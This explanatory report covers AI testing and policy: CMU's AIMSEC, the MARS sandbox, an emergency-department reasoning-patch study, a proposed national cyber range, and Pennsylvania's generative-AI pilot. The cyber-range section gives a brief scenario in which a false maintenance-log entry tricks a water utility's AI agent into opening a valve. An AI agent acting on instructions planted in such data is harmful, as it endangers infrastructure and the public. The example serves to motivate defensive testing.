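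The third phase is broader than much of what is called red teaming of chatbots, in which testers type prompts until the model produces something forbidden. A pharmacist on the team would know which drug names people confuse, and which of those confusions can kill. Red teaming is older in computer security, where teams attack a whole organisation, including its staff and passwords. AIMSEC lists a 2025 technical report, by Sinha, Lucassen and colleagues, on what testers of generative AI can learn from that tradition.

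AIMSEC also wants evaluation to start earlier, so that developers produce evidence along with the model. This partly answers the objection that outside audits could not keep up with products that change every week. An auditor who has good test records can repeat the relevant tests with little effort, but then depends on records the developer made.

In September 2026 AIMSEC released MARS (Model-Agnostic Rigorous Sandbox), an open-source environment for testing AI systems. A sandbox is an isolated computer where an AI agent can run commands and change files without affecting real systems, and "model-agnostic" means that testers can use it with any developer's model. Its established competitor is Inspect, a free evaluation framework maintained by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI has helped CAISI and the research groups METR and Apollo Research adopt its sandboxing tools. A common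 test environment makes results easier to compare, so MARS will probably matter most if it works alongside Inspect or does something Inspect cannot.

### A test on emergency patients

The most detailed result Krishnan co-authored concerns hospital emergency departments. In *Closing Reasoning Gaps in Clinical Agents with Differential Reasoning Learning*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve small language models by correcting their reasoning as well as their answers. NIST partly funded the work by Krishnan and his CMU colleague Rema Padman.

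The method compares two accounts of the same case, one by the small model and one that draws on physicians' explanations. A larger model turns each account into a diagram that links facts about the patient to possible diagnoses and to actions such as tests. It identifies what the small model missed, invented or connected wrongly. Errors about diagnoses count one and a half times as much as errors about facts, and errors about actions count double. The larger model writes a short instruction for each error, for example to ask whether an elderly patient who has fallen lives alone. For each new case, a keyword search selects the most relevant instructions to add to the small model's prompt, so the small model doesn't need to be retrained.

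The researchers used 436 visits to a large urban emergency department. In half of them, the patient came back within nine days and was admitted to hospital. The models had to predict which patients these were, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model and help given | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), no help | 49.9% |
| Llama 3.1 with instructions | 65.2% |
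| Qwen3 (8 billion parameters), no help | 57.0% |
| Qwen3 with worked examples from the same hospital | 77.8% |
| Qwen3 with instructions | 81.3% |

Most of Qwen3's 24-point gain came from the worked examples. Showing the model a few solved cases from the same hospital raised its score by nearly 21 points, and the more elaborate method added about 3.5. Three models that other teams had trained on medical questions scored between 48% and 54%, so general medical training helped little on this task. On exam-style medical questions, the method gained only two to four points, which is two to four more correct answers on each 100-question test.

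The even split also makes the result look better than it would in practice, because most emergency patients do not come back to be admitted. If 20 of every 1,000 did, and the model was right about 81% of each group, it would correctly flag 16 of the 20 but also flag about 186 patients who would not return. A hospital could use such a list for cheap follow-up phone calls, but not to decide whom to keep in the hospital. In its August 2026 summary, AIMSEC reports that the method brings small models to as much as 86% of a large model's performance, and presents this as a benefit for small and rural hospitals. That figure is relative to the large model's performance, not the share of predictions that were right.

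The study belongs to AIMSEC's model testing phase and used old records. Three clinicians reviewed the reasoning and mostly agreed with the corrections, but they found problems the method had missed. Showing that patients do better would require a field test.

### A national network of test sites

On 7 October 2026 AIMSEC announced a policy memo, *A National Federated Agentic Cyber Range*, by Krishnan, Eric Heim and Vyas Sekar. A cyber range is a closed network that imitates real computer systems so people can practise attacks and defences without doing damage. The memo proposes a national network of accredited sites that would follow shared rules and evaluate software safely. The sites would help organisations that cannot afford their own testing, and pass verified findings to the bodies that coordinate repairs.

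A rural water company, for example, might want an AI agent to adjust its pumps. A test site could build a copy of the control system and let another agent attack it. If a false entry in the maintenance log tricked the agent into opening a valve, the site would confirm and report the flaw, so other water companies could learn of it before buying the same product. Accreditation matters because these companies would have to trust findings from sites they do not run.

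AI agents could also make the ranges more realistic. According to Route Fifty's *How cyber ranges can help build trust in AI* (2026), Simon Vernon of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, complained that ranges can feel "static", and other speakers welcomed the idea of AI that responds to what participants do. An attacker that adapts is a harder test than a fixed script, but it is also harder to repeat exactly, which could make results from different sites difficult to compare.

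The Defense Department already runs something similar. The Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range Complex* describes several facilities on a shared network that keeps work at different classification levels separate. This suggests the engineering is feasible, but the complex serves the department's own testers, trainers and buyers. The memo's network would extend that kind of service to organisations such as the water company.

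Its findings would go to a federal clearinghouse called Gold Eagle and to VINCE, the platform where researchers and software makers have coordinated the disclosure of flaws since 2020. CMU's CERT hosted VINCE with funding from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. But three weeks before AIMSEC announced the memo, CISA launched a replacement, VINCE-NT, which it hosts and manages itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). The test sites could presumably send their findings to the new system. The change is more awkward for Krishnan's older argument, because the government moved a central part of CERT's work out of an FFRDC three years after he presented CERT as the model for AI.

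### Whether AI failures can be repaired like software bugs

A conventional bug is usually in particular lines of code. An engineer can reproduce it, change the code and confirm that it is gone. The model in the nurse's case makes its error in 6 of 100 long notes, and nobody can trace the error to a particular line. A catalogue entry would therefore need to include the test notes, the exact model version and the failure rate, and "fixed" would have to mean that the rate had fallen below an agreed level.

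Analysts would need about 300 notes in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the model now fails less than 1% of the time. They would need about 300,000 to be equally confident of a failure rate below one in 100,000, which engineers call "five nines" reliability. AIMSEC lists a 2026 paper by Kim, Kolter and colleagues on measuring five-nines reliability with fewer samples, and the ALRT would depend heavily on such methods.

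In the emergency department study, Liu and colleagues' written instructions, which they call "patches", corrected many errors without any change to the model. A hospital can also read the patches and delete bad ones. But the patched model still got almost a fifth of cases wrong. In one case, the automated checker marked a correct prediction as wrong, so the patches need checking too. AI failures can probably be catalogued much as software bugs are, but an ALRT would more often reduce them than eliminate them.

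Companies may also prefer to keep failures quiet, since a report to the ALRT could help a competitor or a plaintiff's lawyer. Krishnan's testimony includes neither a duty to report nor legal protection for those who do. Outsiders find many ordinary security flaws by examining the software themselves, but a user of a closed AI model sees only its answers. For cyberattacks, Congress passed a law in 2022 that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA. Aviation relies more on protecting people who report. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional ones. The aviation model seems the better fit for the nurse, who has nothing to gain from a report and might fear blame.

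An ALRT would also need enough staff. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds details such as severity to public reports of software flaws. In 2024 it fell far behind, with thousands of entries awaiting analysis. In August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the database. Nick Leiserson, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek replied in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*. They proposed four structural changes to the wider system for cataloguing flaws because, they argued, AI-driven threats are outpacing it. If NIST struggles with bugs that have a clear location, a catalogue of AI failures that each need hundreds of test runs would need a much larger budget per entry.

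Gold Eagle is the government's main response to the growing number of reports of software flaws. The White House launched it in July 2026 with CISA and the Treasury and Defense departments to pool these reports, rank the flaws and coordinate repairs. It cannot order a company to fix anything, and the administration had not publicly settled which agency would run it day to day, according to *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (SC Media, 2026). A month later, CISA and the Treasury released a reporting tool that spots duplicate reports and helps validate them (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but they expected the programme to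 help organisations decide what to patch first.

Other bodies test AI for particular purposes. CAISI evaluates advanced models for the Commerce Department. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) introduces Mjölnir, which evaluates models that help plan and run the power grid. Livermore is an FFRDC, so this is close to the arrangement Krishnan recommended, but it covers only one industry. The nurse's report about the blood thinner would not fit well in any of these programmes, since nobody attacked the tool and it has nothing to do with the grid. The public AI Incident Database could record it, but someone else would have to find the fault in the model and warn the insurer and the pharmacy.

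## AI at work and in Pennsylvania's state government

Krishnan expects AI to affect workers in almost every industry, and he accepts that it may take over some jobs, as earlier technologies did. In a lecture at Lehigh University in February 2025, he mainly argued that a person and an AI system can do better work together than either could alone. Scientists could use AI to test hypotheses, for instance, but would still need their own expertise to decide which to prioritise. According to *Ramayya Krishnan explores AI's impact*, a report of the lecture in the student newspaper The Brown and White, he also thought people's critical thinking and problem-solving would always be needed. AI has become much better at solving problems since then, so that part of his forecast is less certain than the rest.

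Much of the argument about AI and employment depends on the difference between a task and a job. A benefits caseworker reads applications, checks documents, writes letters and talks to families, and AI may take over writing the letters long before it can do the rest. Neil Thompson, who directs the FutureTech research group at MIT, discusses this pattern in Lorica's *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (2026), a podcast interview.

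Automating tasks can still eliminate jobs. If AI saved each of 100 caseworkers a fifth of the working day, 80 of them could handle the same number of applications, and their employer could cut 20 posts. If the workload also grew by 25%, all 100 would be busy again. Krishnan raised this second possibility in Lisbon in November 2025, where he spoke on a panel about the future of work. He told a reporter that the amount of work does not have to stay fixed, because "you can increase the pie" (interview in CMU Portugal's *CMU scholar Ramayya Krishnan participates in the Responsible AI Forum 2025*). He did not predict that the amount of work would grow, and whether it does probably depends on the kind of work. A software company may find buyers for 25% more software, but a benefits office has only as many applicants as there are people in need. Krishnan also doubted that data centres would provide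 lasting jobs, since they take many people to build and very few to run.

### Retraining and changing occupations

In 2023 Krishnan told senators that the success of his other proposals depended partly on teaching AI skills at every level from primary school to community college. He also suggested wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone loses a job and has to take a worse-paid one. If a clerk's pay fell from $50,000 a year to $40,000, a scheme that covered half the loss would pay $5,000 a year for a limited time. This makes it easier to accept a new job quickly, but it doesn't help someone who cannot find one.

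Community colleges would have to do much of the teaching, but they have little money for it. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, counts $265 million in federal grants for community college training since 2021, which is less than $2 for each American worker. It also describes the country's training programmes as fragmented and hard to expand.

Krishnan is developing software to help people move between occupations, according to *Professor Ramayya Krishnan*, a profile from SCAI, a Singapore AI conference. Other researchers have built similar tools, which recommend moves between occupations that require overlapping skills. *Skill-driven Recommendations for Job Transition Pathways* (2020), an Australian study, applies this method to domestic cleaners at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Job adverts had fallen sharply in the tool's first six recommendations, while the seventh, caring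 for elderly and disabled people, was growing.

*Graph-Based Analysis of AI-Driven Labor Market Transitions* (2026), which uses data on 10,000 Egyptian jobs, includes a harder move, from data entry clerk to administrative manager. The estimated risk of automation falls from 78.5% to 29%. But the two jobs share only 12% of their combined skills, and the clerk would have to learn 35 new ones, including budgeting and team leadership. The researchers call the move viable, which seems optimistic because an office with 20 clerks may need only one manager.

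### What job adverts can and cannot show

Career advice of this kind requires current information about which occupations are growing. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked Krishnan what data policymakers needed, he called the federal statistical agencies "great assets" because they cover the whole population, rural and urban. But he said in the Senate Commerce Committee record that they do not publish often enough to track rapid change. Companies such as LinkedIn, Workday and the job-ad analytics firm Lightcast have much more current data, but only about the people and employers they cover. He wanted the government to combine the two sources for particular decisions.

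Some official figures are timely. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the unemployment rate comes out every month, from a Census Bureau survey. But the survey provides limited detail because it covers only roughly 60,000 households, or about one in 2,200. In a region with 10,000 office clerks, it would reach four or five of them.

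Job adverts can provide that detail, but they can also mislead. Suppose employers in the region advertise half of their clerical vacancies online, and the number of adverts drops from 1,000 one year to 600 the next. The drop has at least two possible explanations.

| | First year | Second year, if fewer clerks quit | Second year, if employers replace fewer leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks at the start | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
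| Clerks who leave | 2,000 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Clerks hired | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Online adverts | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Clerks at the end | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,200 |

Adverts fall by 40% in both cases, but 800 jobs disappear in one and none in the other. An official who saw only the adverts might pay to retrain clerks whose jobs were safe. The official would also miss any losses at small firms that hire by word of mouth. Officials could use the adverts to decide where to look first, and payroll records or a larger survey could then show which explanation was right.

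Governments have begun this work. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed a research hub in the Labor Department to study AI's effect on jobs, and state workforce agencies are improving a national exchange of current job openings, according to the Education Commission of the States. The MIT Press Reader's *America's Workforce Desperately Needs a Data Overhaul* goes further than Krishnan, arguing that new workforce statistics should come from outside government because the federal bureaucracy is an obstacle. That would lose the main advantage of official data unless outside organizations could also reach people who leave no trace on commercial websites.

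Krishnan referred Klobuchar to a forthcoming report from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. His CMU colleague Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist, co-chaired the committee, which later called for public-private partnerships to share real-time data on skills, wages and continuing education, much as Krishnan had recommended. The committee was more worried about jobs than he was at Lehigh. According to Work Shift's *Ensuring That AI Helps Workers*, it thought AI might automate more non-routine tasks, increase demand for "elite expertise" and displace middle-skill workers. Clerks' share of the economy could then shrink even if the economy grew.

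### Whether retraining is enough

Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* recommends targeted policies that governments adjust as they learn more. It argues that sweeping intervention would be a mistake because AI will affect some workers much more than others. Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University disagrees, arguing in Digital Planet's *Upskilling for workers cannot keep up with the speed of AI-driven disruption* that traditional training programmes cannot match the pace of change and that governments must rethink the safety net.

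They disagree mainly about speed and breadth. A two-year college course helps a clerk only if the occupation it leads to still exists in two years and has vacancies. If many occupations shrink at once, training mostly changes who gets the few openings. Krishnan is closer to Brookings, although wage insurance is a safety-net measure. Chakravorti's approach has the practical advantage that the government does not have to predict which jobs will be lost, because unemployment benefits pay out only if people lose their jobs, whereas training has to start before anyone knows which jobs those will be.

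The evidence from 2026 does not settle the matter. In a survey by the consulting firm Mercer, 99% of chief executives expected AI to reduce their headcount within two years, as IBTimes UK reported in *99% of CEOs Expect AI Layoffs by 2028* (2026). The survey measured expectations, and an executive who planned to cut ten posts out of 10,000 could have given the same answer as one who planned to cut half. Official unemployment figures do not show whether AI caused a job loss.

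Statistics on pay and productivity are just as hard to interpret. If a company has five workers who earn $40,000 and five who earn $80,000, cutting two of the lower-paid jobs raises average pay from $60,000 to $65,000 without giving anyone a raise. Output per hour can also rise because less productive workers lose their jobs, or because companies have bought better equipment of any kind. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to compare similar employers that adopted it at different times.

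### Pennsylvania's order and its advisers

In Lisbon, Krishnan said that AI's effect on a country would depend largely on how well small firms and public bodies adopted it. Pennsylvania, his own state, began trying to adopt it well earlier than most. On 20 September 2023, eight days after Krishnan's Senate testimony, Governor Josh Shapiro came to CMU to sign an executive order on how state agencies could use generative AI. The order sets out ten values, including accuracy, privacy, fairness and "employee empowerment". It also created a Generative AI Governing Board to weigh purchases and projects against those values and to look for pilot projects, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Josh Shapiro Signs Executive Order*. The board consists of senior officials from Shapiro's administration, so it is not the independent check that Krishnan wanted for high-stakes uses.

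Shapiro named Carnegie Mellon's Block Center as an adviser to the board. The center ran workshops for board members on the basics of AI, privacy and security, and using procurement to control what agencies buy. Its staff also met the state's director of emerging technologies every month. Six graduate students compared Pennsylvania's plans with those of neighbouring states and built a tool to help employees choose suitable AI for a problem, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Shapiro Unveils AI Pilot Program Results at Carnegie Mellon*.

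Krishnan was the centre's faculty director throughout this period, but the state and the university attribute no specific advice to him. CMU's president, Farnam Jahanian, and the machine learning professor Rayid Ghani spoke for the university at the signing, according to Carnegie Mellon's *Gov. Shapiro Visits CMU*. Most of Krishnan's influence probably came through the centre's work.

### The ChatGPT trial

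On the board's recommendation, the state launched a trial of ChatGPT Enterprise, a business version of OpenAI's chatbot, in January 2024. Employees could not enter sensitive information, and residents would not interact with the chatbot directly, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's launch announcement (2024). Of the 175 employees from 14 agencies who took part, 48% had never used ChatGPT. Licences, training and support cost $108,000, according to Spotlight PA (2025).

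Participants filled in a short survey every two weeks for about eight weeks and another at the end, and they could join weekly focus groups. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) reports that more than 85% described the experience as positive and that, on average, they estimated they had saved 95 minutes a day. Writing made up 36% of the reported uses and research 27%. One team used ChatGPT to help merge 93 technology policies, totaling more than 500 pages, into 34. A participant with legal questions had much worse results because ChatGPT kept citing cases that did not exist or did not contain the law it described.

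Participants estimated the 95-minute saving from memory, and they were volunteers, many with postgraduate degrees. They also spent an average of 35 minutes a day using ChatGPT, and it is unclear whether they subtracted this time. If they did not, the net saving was an hour. In *Shapiro Administration Expands Artificial Intelligence Collaboration with Carnegie Mellon University*, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania has since described the 95 minutes as the saving per day "when using generative AI", which suggests that the figure covers only days when participants used it.

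That matters because 48% of respondents used ChatGPT only occasionally. If they used it one day in five, the 48% who were regular users used it every day, and the remaining 4% never used it, the average saving would be 55 minutes per working day. Only 136 participants gave feedback, and if the other 39 saved nothing, the average would fall to about 43 minutes.

Even the lowest of these figures would easily justify the licence. The state now pays $25 a month per user, and an employee who earns $30 an hour covers that by saving 50 minutes a month. But a manager who planned staffing around a saving of 95 minutes a day could leave an office badly understaffed. ABC11's *AI study by state, NCCU reveals most found Chat GPT helpful* reports a lower estimate from a trial in North Carolina, 30 to 60 minutes or more a day. Pennsylvania could have learned more by giving licences to a random half of the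 volunteers and timing both halves on the same work, including time spent correcting mistakes.

### What the state has done since

Shapiro announced the results at CMU in March 2025 and soon expanded the programme. A year later, more than 3,000 of the state's roughly 80,000 employees, across 35 agencies, were using generative AI, and 6,500 more were taking the training that the state requires before they can use it. The state also uses AI for more than writing, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Expands Safe and Responsible AI Across State Government*. Its human services department has used AI to check nearly 400,000 documents uploaded by benefit applicants, and the software flagged about 30% of them for problems such as blurring. A rebuilt chatbot for unemployment benefits gives only answers that staff have approved and passes other questions to a person.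 The number of people whose enquiries it handled without staff rose by about 65%.

These figures measure activity, but not how many of the flagged documents were actually unreadable or how many people got the right answer from the chatbot. Krishnan's validation reports would cover such questions, which matter because a mistake about unemployment benefits can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

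Pennsylvania's state employees have some protection through an agreement negotiated by SEIU Local 668, a union that represents 10,000 state workers. Under the agreement, people will review what generative AI produces, and a public employee must be a person. The union's president, Steve Catanese, knows of no other state with such an agreement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* (2026). Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, asks whether the reviewers have enough training to notice subtle errors. Checking also takes time, and an office that adopted AI to save time will be tempted to do less of it.

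State officials stress that AI has made government more efficient without eliminating jobs. But a government, like the clerks' employers, can shrink its workforce without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave. Publishing staff numbers for each occupation alongside the number of AI users would show whether this is happening.
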